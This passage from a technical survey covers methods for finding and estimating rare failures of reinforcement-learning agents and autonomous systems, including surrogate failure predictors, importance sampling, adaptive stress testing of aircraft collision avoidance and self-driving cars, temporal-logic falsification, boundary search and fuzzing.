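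*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) tested the assumption on three more agents, which parked a car, made a humanoid walk and drove along a road. Its tool, Indago, also learns from training failures, but it improves its candidates step by step instead of only picking the best of a random batch. It starts from a situation in which the agent failed during training, finds the parameter that most affects the predicted chance of failure, and changes that parameter to raise the prediction. The table shows how many of 100 generated tests ended in failure, averaged over ten runs. One version of Indago uses hill climbing, which keeps altering one candidate, and the other uses a genetic algorithm, which also combines parts of different candidates.

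| Method | Parking | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random batch (Uesato and colleagues) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella preferred hill climbing because its failures were more varied. They also checked that the failures were avoidable. After further training on the failed situations, each agent learned to handle them.

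These results support the assumption, since predictors trained on old failures did find new ones, even though they were poor classifiers. For driving, only 25% of the situations that the predictor labelled as failures were failures, and it identified only 12% of all failures. Such a predictor can still guide a search, which needs only a rough indication of which changes make a situation harder. But the agents failed in about 1% of random tests, much more often than the Humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues, so the results are weaker evidence about very rare failures.

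Biagiola and Tonella then trained new agents under easier conditions until replaying the training failures was no better than random testing in parking and walking, and only slightly better in driving. The parking and driving agents also left only 17 and 13 failures to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella therefore trained the predictor on a graded measure of how close each episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Indago then found 3, 12 and 10 failures per 100 tests, against at most 2 for replay. Successful episodes therefore still contained information about the agent's weaknesses when replaying failures was no longer useful. However, someone has to define a suitable measure for each task. Episode length, the measure for parking, worked no better than recording only whether the episode failed.

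All these predictors also need the agent's training records, as *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out about Indago and a similar tool, STARLA. An outside tester who receives only the finished agent may not have those records.

### Failures that the predictor misses

A predictor that misses some kinds of failure does limited harm when the aim is to find one failure, because the search may still find a failure of another kind. When the aim is to estimate risk, the missed failures can make the estimate too low.

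Suppose the hard starts in the worked example are of two equally common kinds, and the predictor mistakes the second kind for easy. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the sampler then picks the second kind only about four times. There is a 62% chance that the test will produce failures only from starts of the first kind. In that case, the tester typically sees about 12 failures and estimates the failure probability at 0.00045, with an apparent standard error of about 30%. The true value is more than twice as high, and the tester could not detect the error from the results.

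*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the error can be much larger. In its example, a single condition X follows a standard normal distribution, the system fails if X is either very high or very low, and the sampler concentrates on the high side. If failures occur above 4 and below −3, about 98% of them are on the low side, but a sampler centred on 4 almost never samples there. Its estimate of the failure probability settles near 0.00003, while the true value is about 0.0014. The estimate still looks precise because the measured scatter stays small.

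Uesato and colleagues took several precautions against such blind spots:

- Their predictors learned from weaker agents and so tended to overestimate the danger, which is the safer direction.
- The Humanoid predictor compared each pose with the most similar ones on record, and moved its forecast towards 50% if none was close.
- A tester can replace √f with another power of f. A power below one half spreads the tests more evenly, which helps if f is too low in places.
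- A tester can run random testing alongside and use its estimate if it finds several failures. This costs at most twice as much as random testing alone.

The last precaution limits the amount of testing better than it limits the error. If random testing finds no failures, the estimate depends entirely on the predictor, and any failures the predictor misses then distort the estimate most. Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampler must have covered all the important failures, because its estimates would otherwise have varied widely. They could check this against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million Humanoid ones, but a developer who could run that many wouldn't need the predictor.

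*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a "defensive mixture", in which a fixed share of the tests comes from the ordinary distribution. If that share is 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10. With bounded weights, it is possible to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen level of confidence. The mixture doesn't help to find what the predictor missed, however. For those failures, a tester can count only on the ordinary tests, so if these are a tenth of the total and all of them pass, the 3/n bound becomes 30/n. (The same difficulty arises for language models, where *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes estimates that collapse when the sampler neglects some of the harmful outputs.)

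Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure probability rather than an exact estimate. Their classifier draws a boundary around the failures that is deliberately too wide, so that it leaves none out, and importance sampling then estimates the probability of landing inside it. A poor classifier makes the bound higher than necessary but not wrong. The guarantee requires that if some conditions cause a failure, conditions harsher in every respect do too. That is plausible for some physical systems, but an agent controlled by a neural network could well crash at a moderate speed and not at a higher one.

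### Sampling at every step

All the methods so far choose conditions once, before the episode begins. Many real failures depend on what happens later, such as a series of gusts or sensor errors. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a sampler that picks a new disturbance at each step, depending on the current state. The weight of a failure is then a product over all T steps:

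W = [d(x₁|s₁) / q(x₁|s₁)] × … × [d(x_T|s_T) / q(x_T|s_T)],

where d is the ordinary probability density of disturbance x in state s, and q is the sampler's.

The main difficulty is that each failure's weight is a product of many ratios, one for each disturbance. If the sampler makes each of 20 disturbances twice as likely as in real use, the resulting failure has a weight of about one millionth. If it makes each of them half as likely, the weight is about a million, and one such episode outweighs all the others. Delecki and colleagues limit this problem by training the sampler to produce failure trajectories in the same proportions as they occur in ordinary use. The sampler starts out close to the ordinary disturbances. After each round, it learns from a set of trajectories that favours those close to failure and those likely in real use. This again requires a graded measure of closeness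 to failure.

In one test, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright despite random pushes. The sampler learned to push the pendulum whichever way it was already leaning, and so found failures on both sides, while 200 ordinary trajectories contained none. Across four systems, its estimates were more accurate than those of random testing and earlier importance sampling methods. But it learns from trajectories it generates itself, so it can miss a kind of failure that those trajectories never come near.

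### Learning from the current agent

Some later methods learn from the system under test instead of relying on weaker agents. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a fast-to-evaluate statistical model of the system to the test results so far, uses it to choose the next tests, and then applies importance sampling.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on robots they were also trying to improve. They trained a network on the current policy's successes and failures to score the risk of each situation. In experiments with several rounds of training, they collected new results after each update. For a simulated four-legged robot, they used the score to choose the bumps and hollows in its path, but chose a small share of the terrain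 at random so that any terrain could still appear. The original policy failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 ordinary runs, so 120,000 random runs would have produced about 43 failures. The guided runs produced at least 681. Retraining on risky situations, and switching to the retrained policy when the score was high, reduced the estimated failure rate to about 1.5 in 10,000.

Another experiment applied the method to a physical robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, where every test takes real time. The estimated failure rate, based on 50 weighted trials, dropped from 11.2% to 3.7% (95% intervals of 6.2–16.7% and 1.3–6.6%). The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the trials were worth only about 12 equally weighted ones. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the risk score.

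That uncertainty matters more here than for Uesato and colleagues, because He and colleagues used the same score to select training data, decide which policy controls the robot, and choose the tests. If the score misses some kind of failure, the robot gets little practice at avoiding it, the safer policy may not take over when it occurs, and the tests rarely include it. A separate predictor for testing, or a larger share of random tests, would make the gap easier to notice.

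## Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

An adversary free to choose any disturbance at every step can make almost any agent fail, as it did on the long ledge by causing twelve slips in a row. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. The adversary is a reinforcement learner that loses a little reward for a common disturbance, more for a rare one, and a great deal if the episode ends without a failure.

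*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its use on software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Engineers still use it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, presents it among the methods for testing ship control systems.

### From probabilities to rewards

Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, and let p(xₜ | sₜ) be its probability in state sₜ under a model of ordinary conditions. (For continuous quantities such as wind speed, p is a probability density.) If E is the set of failure states, the problem is to

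maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being in E.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas this is a product of probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and since a larger number always has a larger logarithm, the same path comes out on top. The adversary can therefore receive log p(xₜ | sₜ) as its reward for each step. The constraint becomes a penalty. In the version that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend, the adversary receives:

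- about log p(x | s) for each step while the episode continues;
- 0 on reaching a failure;
- −α − βd if time runs out first, where α is a large constant, d measures how far the episode was from a failure, and β sets how much that distance counts.

Suppose a drone hovers three metres from a wall and its faulty controller never corrects for drift. Each second, the air is calm with probability 0.68, a moderate gust pushes the drone one metre towards the wall with probability 0.30, or a strong gust pushes it two metres with probability 0.02. The drone fails if it reaches the wall within three seconds. With α = 100 and β = 1, some of the adversary's options score as follows.

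| Wind | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm, calm | 0.314 | −1.16 | −103 | −104.16 |
| Moderate, moderate, calm | 0.061 | −2.79 | −101 | −103.79 |
| Strong, strong | 0.0004 | −7.82 | 0 | −7.82 |
| Strong, moderate | 0.006 | −5.12 | 0 | −5.12 |
| Moderate, moderate, moderate | 0.027 | −3.61 | 0 | −3.61 |

The best option is three moderate gusts, the most likely way to hit the wall. Without the penalty, the adversary would leave the air calm. The distance term makes a near miss score slightly better than calm air, which guides the adversary before it finds a failure.

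The penalty α also determines how unlikely a failure can be before the adversary prefers a harmless episode. Without the distance term, a failure scores higher than a harmless episode only if it is more than e^(−α) times as likely. This excludes practically no failures at α = 100, but at α = 2 calm air would score −3.16, higher than every crash.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer note that no other failure can be more likely than the likeliest one. The others' combined likelihood can still be higher. The drone hits the wall in 5.8% of episodes, and three moderate gusts account for less than half of those crashes.

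### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that watches for nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, but took five seconds to react to the first and three seconds to later ones.

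The US aviation regulator supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the team could not see its internal state. They had the adversary choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. A seed fixes the outcome of each random draw, so replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight. The list of seeds used so far can therefore represent the hidden state.

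The adversary learned by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. Each round works like this:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed here, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
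2. At points with many visits, occasionally add a new random seed.
3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the flight with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and remember the best complete flight so far.

Random seeds produce disturbances at their ordinary frequencies, so the search starts as random testing and gradually concentrates on sequences that lead towards a collision.

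The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random testing of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. These figures are not failure rates, because the encounters began with aircraft already on course to come close. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters were not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a possible collision.

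Several failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so by the time the pilot obeyed an order to climb, that pilot's aircraft was below the other one. With three aircraft, the messages used to coordinate which aircraft climb and which descend could conflict for all three at once, and all three pilots then received the same instruction. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it.

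Other failures were even less likely than the search implied. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft just before passing it. The search depends on an accurate model of how likely each event is, and the simulator left out the earlier traffic alert that real pilots would have received.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and its predecessor, TCAS, does not. They ran a simulator of each system on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for a near-collision with ACAS X and a wide separation with TCAS. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting situations, or 27,000 in total. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these, and when the team reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39. The 28 paths came from ten starting situations and the 39 from 22. Comparing the number of starting situations is probably fairer, because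 paths with the same start may be close copies. ACAS X also did better than TCAS in large random simulations, where it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before alerting pilots. This reduces unnecessary alerts, but the differential search also showed that it can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In several of these cases, TCAS prevented the collision by alerting earlier, which suggests that the failure was avoidable. The comparison doesn't prove this, because once the two systems give different instructions, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators.

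### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning on the road

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car followed a fixed set of driving rules and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The team compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

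| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues conclude that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search. That is true of the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43% as many. They calculated the tree search totals by multiplying the average for one run by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. A single run took about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario and 16 million in the third, still more than deep learning needed. In the second, a single run took only 18,500 steps, far fewer than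 deep learning needed.

Part of the difference in reward comes from the seeds, because tree search could not use them to set the sensor errors to exactly zero, and many tiny errors add up over an episode. Without these errors, tree search's reward in the first scenario would have been −71, close to deep learning's −62.

Both methods needed a new search for every starting situation. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) instead trained one network on a continuous range of starting positions and speeds. They divided the range into 32 regions and found a collision in every one, compared with 21 for tree search and 29 for the earlier deep-learning method. However, they ran the older methods only from the centre of each region and let the new one start anywhere inside it. When the new method was also limited to the centres,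 it found 25 collisions. Its clearer advantages were that those collisions were more likely on average and that it needed only one round of training.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated failures

In the first and third of the crossing scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame. Rewarding likely disturbances did not prevent this, because any collision counted as a failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report a more extreme case in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. In all 25 failures they generated for a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it.

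To exclude unavoidable crashes, they counted a collision as a failure only if the car was at fault, meaning that it had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen share of the episode. No collisions would occur if everyone obeyed these rules, which use each road user's speed, reaction time and braking ability to define a safe distance, and prescribe how to respond when the distance becomes too small. In a test with one pedestrian, the original adversary mostly found crashes for which the car was not responsible. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every recorded crash, usually for more than a quarter of the episode. In one crash, sensor errors caused it to drive straight into a pedestrian without stopping.

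Fault is easier to compute than avoidability, but the two can differ. A car may obey every rule and still miss a chance to swerve clear, or break a rule when the crash was already unavoidable. The finding of fault also depends on the values set in the rules, such as how hard a car is expected to brake.

To discourage repetition, Corso and colleagues replaced the reward of 0 for a failure with a bonus that grew with the failure's difference from the best ones already found. To measure this difference, they split each trajectory into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between corresponding segments.

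| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car follows another too closely | 0 | 6 |

The search now found two kinds of failure that a developer could act on, although pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and left combining them to future work.

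### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

Adaptive stress testing needs many thousands of simulated steps, which is a problem when a realistic simulator takes seconds to compute each one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, first look for a failure in a cheap, simplified simulator. This failure may not occur in the realistic simulator, where the car might brake a little sooner. They use it as a demonstration for the backward algorithm, a method of learning hard tasks from their final steps:

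1. Replay the demonstration in the realistic simulator up to a point shortly before the crash, and train the adversary to cause a crash from there.
2. As soon as it succeeds, move the starting point a few steps earlier and continue training.
3. Repeat until the adversary can cause a crash from the beginning of the episode.

At each stage the adversary has to learn only a few new steps, because it can already cause a crash from the later ones. It may also depart from the demonstration to correct for differences between the simulators. If it fails at five starting points in a row, the team discards the demonstration as an artifact of the low-fidelity simulator. Many false failures are ruled out at the first few starting points, where episodes are short and need little computation.

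The table compares this with searching the more realistic simulator directly, in four versions of the pedestrian crossing.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Realistic steps, backward algorithm | Realistic steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
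| Simple sensor model in place of laser scanning | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

In the second and third rows, the total number of steps rose, so the method saves time only if the simpler simulator is much faster than the realistic one. In the first three rows, the adversary also began with the network it had trained in the simpler simulator. Starting with a new network took between 13,320 and 19,760 steps in the realistic simulator but was more dependable, because in other trials the reused network sometimes found no failure.

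Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also tried the method on DriveSim, an industrial simulator made by the chip company NVIDIA. They found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days.

The search can overlook failures that have no counterpart in the faster, less realistic simulator, such as those caused by a sensor fault that only the realistic one includes. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer accept this when the aim is to find an instructive failure, but warn that the method could greatly underestimate the probability of failure.

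### Requirements in temporal logic

All these adversaries need someone to define a failure and a measure of distance from it. For a collision, the measure can be the gap between two vehicles. A reward is harder to design for a rule such as "do not overtake on the right except in congested traffic", which depends on a sequence of events. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It combines simple conditions with words like "and", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until", sometimes with time limits.

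A robustness score then measures how comfortably a trajectory satisfies a formula. A positive score means that the trajectory meets the requirement, and a negative one means that it violates it. The score follows the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| The gap is more than 5 metres | Gap minus 5 |
| Not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
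| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A | The lowest score of A at any time |
| Eventually A | The highest score of A at any time |

Suppose a car must always keep a gap of more than 5 metres. If the gap is 12, 7, 6 and 9 metres at successive moments, the margins above 5 metres are 7, 2, 1 and 4, and the score is the lowest of these, 1. A change in the traffic that lowers the score to 0.4 brings the car closer to a violation, even though both episodes pass. Falsification uses these gradual changes in the score to search for a starting state and a series of inputs that push it below zero.

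The score has drawbacks as a guide. Because it depends on the single worst moment, most changes to a trajectory leave it unchanged, and it can switch abruptly from one moment or condition to another. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which tries language models as the search method, explains that this makes the score hard to minimise with methods that follow its slope. A change of units can also redirect the search, because if a formula combines a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second, the condition with the smaller number decides the score.

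Lee and colleagues point out that earlier falsification methods sought the trajectory with the lowest score, however improbable, whereas adaptive stress testing, once it has found a failure, ignores how bad it is and looks only for a likelier path to failure.

### Adversaries that can be reused

A typical falsifier returns a fixed series of inputs, such as "brake for two seconds, then accelerate". If the tested car starts five metres further back, the same series may no longer cause a crash. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) therefore trained adversaries that react to the current situation, so that developers could reuse them after changing the tested agent.

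They wrote both the agent's requirement and the adversary's limits in temporal logic, and ranked the limits by importance. At the end of an episode, an adversary that has obeyed all its limits receives the robustness score of "the agent violates its requirement" as its reward. Otherwise it receives a fixed penalty for the most important limit it broke, plus the same penalty for every less important limit, even those it obeyed. The adversary therefore never gains by breaking a more important limit to satisfy a less important one.

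In one test, a traffic light turned red two seconds after the start, and the adversary drove the car in front. It had to make the tested car run the red light without running it itself. It learned to lead the tested car towards the junction and clear it while the light was still yellow. The tested car braked too late and was in the junction when the light turned red. After two and a half hours of training, 64% of episodes ended this way.

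Qin and colleagues tested whether an adversary could be reused by training one to catch a fleeing agent on a four-by-four grid. It succeeded from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for adversaries with random policies. Without retraining, it did as well on a five-by-five grid and against agents that moved faster or slower than the one in training. On a ten-by-ten grid its success rate fell to 9%, still well above the 0.3% for a random adversary.

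They also proved when reuse is guaranteed to work. If the adversary makes the agent violate its requirement by a margin τ, and a change to the system shifts every quantity in the formula by less than τ, the violation remains. For a new starting state, the margin shrinks by at most δ/γᵀ, where δ is the difference in expected reward between the two starting states for the best possible adversary, γ is the discount on later rewards, and T is the number of steps. This second guarantee is weak for long episodes, because dividing by γᵀ magnifies δ about 150 times when γ = 0.99 and T = 500. It also requires training to have found a nearly optimal adversary, which deep reinforcement learning does not ensure.

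### Is reinforcement learning the better falsifier?

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned adversary with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the most promising inputs. The adversary drove a car ahead of several others and had to make them come dangerously close to each other while staying safe itself. The table gives the average number of successful attacks in 1,000 simulations.

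| Scenario | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Line of cars in one lane | 528 | 104 |
| Highway with several lanes | 118 | 155 |

Reinforcement learning did better only on the highway, where the adversary could steer as well as accelerate. Even there, each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, against 2.2 for the cross-entropy method, so it found fewer than half as many failures per hour. Chang and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy method did well in the single lane partly because it filled in a manoeuvre template that suited the scenario. The learned adversary had no template. Its reward also used only the sign of the robustness score, plus bonuses for speed and forward movement, so it did not benefit from gradual changes in the score.

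The paper describes the learned adversary's failures as more realistic because they more closely resembled ordinary driving. On average they did in both scenarios, but the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. The highway crashes the adversary caused scored as more severe, at 0.40 compared with 0.23 on the team's measure of risk.

### The falsifier as a training partner

A developer can also train an agent against failures as the falsifier finds them. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) did this for an emergency braking system and an adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a safe distance. The requirement was never to hit the car ahead or drive backwards.

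They first trained each agent for 200,000 steps without an adversary, since early interference slowed learning. They then ran a falsifier based on the cross-entropy method at regular intervals. Each run produced ten new driving patterns for the car ahead, together with its starting position and speed, and the agent trained on those. The starting gap was always large enough for the agent to avoid a crash.

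For comparison, they trained other agents, some with no adversary and some with an adversary that was itself a reinforcement learner. They trained ten agents by each method and tested them in 28,037 situations based on recordings of German motorway traffic. The table gives the average share of situations that ended in a collision.

| Training | Emergency braking | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
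| No adversary | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Reinforcement-learning adversary | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0 |

The falsifier reduced the braking system's collisions about 300-fold. None of the ten cruise controls trained with it had a collision. By the 3/n rule, a collision-free record of this length would put the failure probability of one such policy below about 1 in 9,300, if the test situations are representative of its use.

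Wang, Nair and Althoff attribute the gap between the two adversaries to their goals, because the reinforcement learner looked for low reward, which need not mean danger. That does not fit the braking system well, because its agent lost reward only for colliding or driving backwards. A more plausible reason is that this reward was the same for a near miss and a wide miss, while the falsifier's robustness score measured how close each came to a crash. The falsifier also chose the starting position of the car ahead, which was random for the reinforcement learner.

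The tests used recorded and random traffic, so they show that the agents became safer in traffic that nobody had chosen to be difficult. Wang, Nair and Althoff did not report how the finished agents performed against a new search for failures. For the humanoid runner and KataGo, a new adversary undid much of the apparent gain from retraining, and the same could happen here. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) has since extended this kind of training to ships, with more complex rules written in temporal logic.

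## Boundary search, fuzzing and the search for varied failures

The adversaries described so far find an agent's weaknesses by running it, often many thousands of times. A tester can also look for dangerous situations before running the agent, because the environment alone determines which states are bad and which lie on the boundary. Tappler and colleagues use a search program that completes the agent's task by trial and error and records the states where it nearly failed. They then put the agent in those states.

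### Solving the task without the agent

The program uses depth-first search, which follows one course of action as far as it can and returns to the last untried option when it gets stuck. It needs only a simulator and a signal for success or a safety violation. In each new state, it works like this:

1. Try every available action several times, since the same action can have different outcomes.
2. Whenever an outcome is a state that the search has not visited before, continue from there.
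3. On reaching an unsafe state, or after trying everything in a state without success, mark the state as a dead end and go back one step.
4. On reaching a goal, stop.

Removing the dead ends leaves a path that completes the task. The states on this path where the search backed out of a dead end are the estimated boundary states.

The paper's small example has states s₀ to s₁₀ and two actions, a and b. The search takes action a from s₀ to s₁ and again from s₁ to s₂. It finds no way from s₂ to the goal, marks s₂ through s₅ as dead ends, and returns to s₁. It then takes b to s₆ and a to s₇. After two more dead ends, s₈ and s₉, it takes b from s₇ to the goal, s₁₀. The successful path is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, and the search reports s₁ and s₇ as boundary states.

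The number of repetitions in the first step comes from the same calculation as the value of a clean test record, with an unseen outcome in place of an unseen failure. To have a chance c of seeing an outcome that has probability p, the search needs

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

tries. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9 this gives 21.9, so the search repeats each action 22 times. The formula covers a single outcome of a single action. If ten states each have one such outcome, the search sees all ten only about 35% of the time.

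The reported states can differ from the true boundary states, mainly because of loops. The search never enters a state twice, so it marks a state as a dead end if every way out leads to states it has already visited. Suppose it starts in cell 2 of the ledge and tries outward steps first. It walks out to the gravel in cell 5, slides to the ground and backtracks to cell 4. An inward step leads to cell 3, which it has already visited, so it marks cell 4 as a dead end, and then cell 3 for the same reason. It then reaches the door from cell 2 and reports cell 2 as the boundary state, although the true one is cell 4. If it tries inward steps first, it usually goes straight through the door and reports nothing.

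Loops matter less in Super Mario Bros., the video game Tappler and colleagues used, because their search could only make Mario run and jump to the right.

### Handing over control at the boundary

In the game, a character called Mario runs through a level full of pits and enemies. To test an agent, Tappler and colleagues replayed the recorded solution up to a chosen point, let the agent play the next 40 steps, and checked whether Mario died. They ran each test ten times and built three sets of tests:

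- The simple suite hands over control at each boundary state.
- The interval suite also hands over a few steps earlier and later along the solution.
- The action-coverage suite stops k steps before each boundary state, forces every possible sequence of k actions, and then hands over. With |A| actions to choose from, this takes |A|ᵏ tests per boundary state.

Some of the forced sequences may leave Mario with no way to survive, so a death in the action-coverage suite is weaker evidence of a fault in the agent.

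They compared agents that had trained for 80,000 episodes with different sets of actions. In the simple suite, an agent that could only run fast and jump to the right died in about 10% of tests, while the agent with the most actions died in about 38%. An agent left to itself may seldom reach the tested states, so these figures are not failure probabilities. The comparison may also favour the first agent, because the search reached the test points with the same two moves, so that agent was probably more familiar with them.

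The agent with the most actions had the fewest problems at the early boundary states, which it had encountered most often in training. But the interval suite exposed failures near the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite missed. On the game's second level, which has more boundary states, even the safest agent died almost every time at several of them.

Agents that earned more reward generally died less, with a correlation of −0.7. Tappler and colleagues also tried a sparser reward, which made the penalty for losing a life larger relative to the other rewards. After 20,000 episodes, these agents were less safe in all but one comparison, possibly because they had learned the game less well.

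The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster. A tester can also reuse the same boundary states for every new agent. But the method works only where a simple search can complete the task, and it finds only the dangers close to one solution. To reach more of the game, Tappler and colleagues inserted, removed and changed actions in the recorded solution and kept the variants that earned high rewards or visited new states. They used these variants to judge how well the agents played from unfamiliar positions. Other researchers use the same process of altering and selecting to look for failures directly.

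### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where a tool keeps altering a program's inputs until the program crashes. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) adapted it to agents. Their inputs are starting conditions, such as the positions of all the cars in a street:

1. Sample a pool of starting conditions at random. These are the seeds.
2. Pick a seed, favouring those where a small change has a large effect on the agent's reward.
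3. Mutate the seed by adding a little random noise, and check that the result is a valid start.
4. Run the agent from there, and record its total reward and the sequence of states.
5. If the agent crashes, save the start as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it earned less reward than its parent or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.
6. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

The score in step 2 is |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖, where r is the reward from the seed, r′ is the reward after a small random change Δ, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of that change. Step 5 lets the search make progress without finding a crash, because a start that lowers the reward a little stays in the pool, and a mutation of it may lower the reward further.

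Deciding whether a sequence is unfamiliar is harder. Comparing a new run with 3,000 stored ones took 157 seconds. Pang and colleagues instead estimate how densely earlier runs cover each part of the state space. Since the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action there, the density of a whole sequence splits into

p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …,

so they need only the density of single states and that of pairs of successive states. A low value means that few earlier runs looked similar. In their illustration, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so its start enters the pool. Updating the estimate raises the density there to 0.048, and similar runs no longer count as new. This check takes 0.25 seconds however many runs came before, but the cost rises steeply with the number of variables in a state. For a simulated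 humanoid, Lin, Meng and Zheng report in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that analysing a single test took about 553 seconds, so they switched the check off.

Pang and colleagues look for crashes because an odd decision is often harmless. They forced a simulated car to steer hard left or right in randomly chosen frames. When they did this in 1% of frames, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. When they did it in 50% of frames, only 11.5% of runs did. A test that counts every inconsistent decision as an error would therefore mostly report errors the car recovers from.

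MDPFuzz ran for 12 hours on each of five systems. Their policies were trained in several ways, including imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. One of the systems, ACAS Xu, is related to the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The figures are averages over three runs.

| System | Mutated starts tried | Crashes found | Tries per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 22 |
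| Car, trained by imitation | 3,167 | 88 | 36 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,602 | 124 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu, neural-network version | 161,543 | 136 | 1,190 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 531,200 | 81 | 6,580 |

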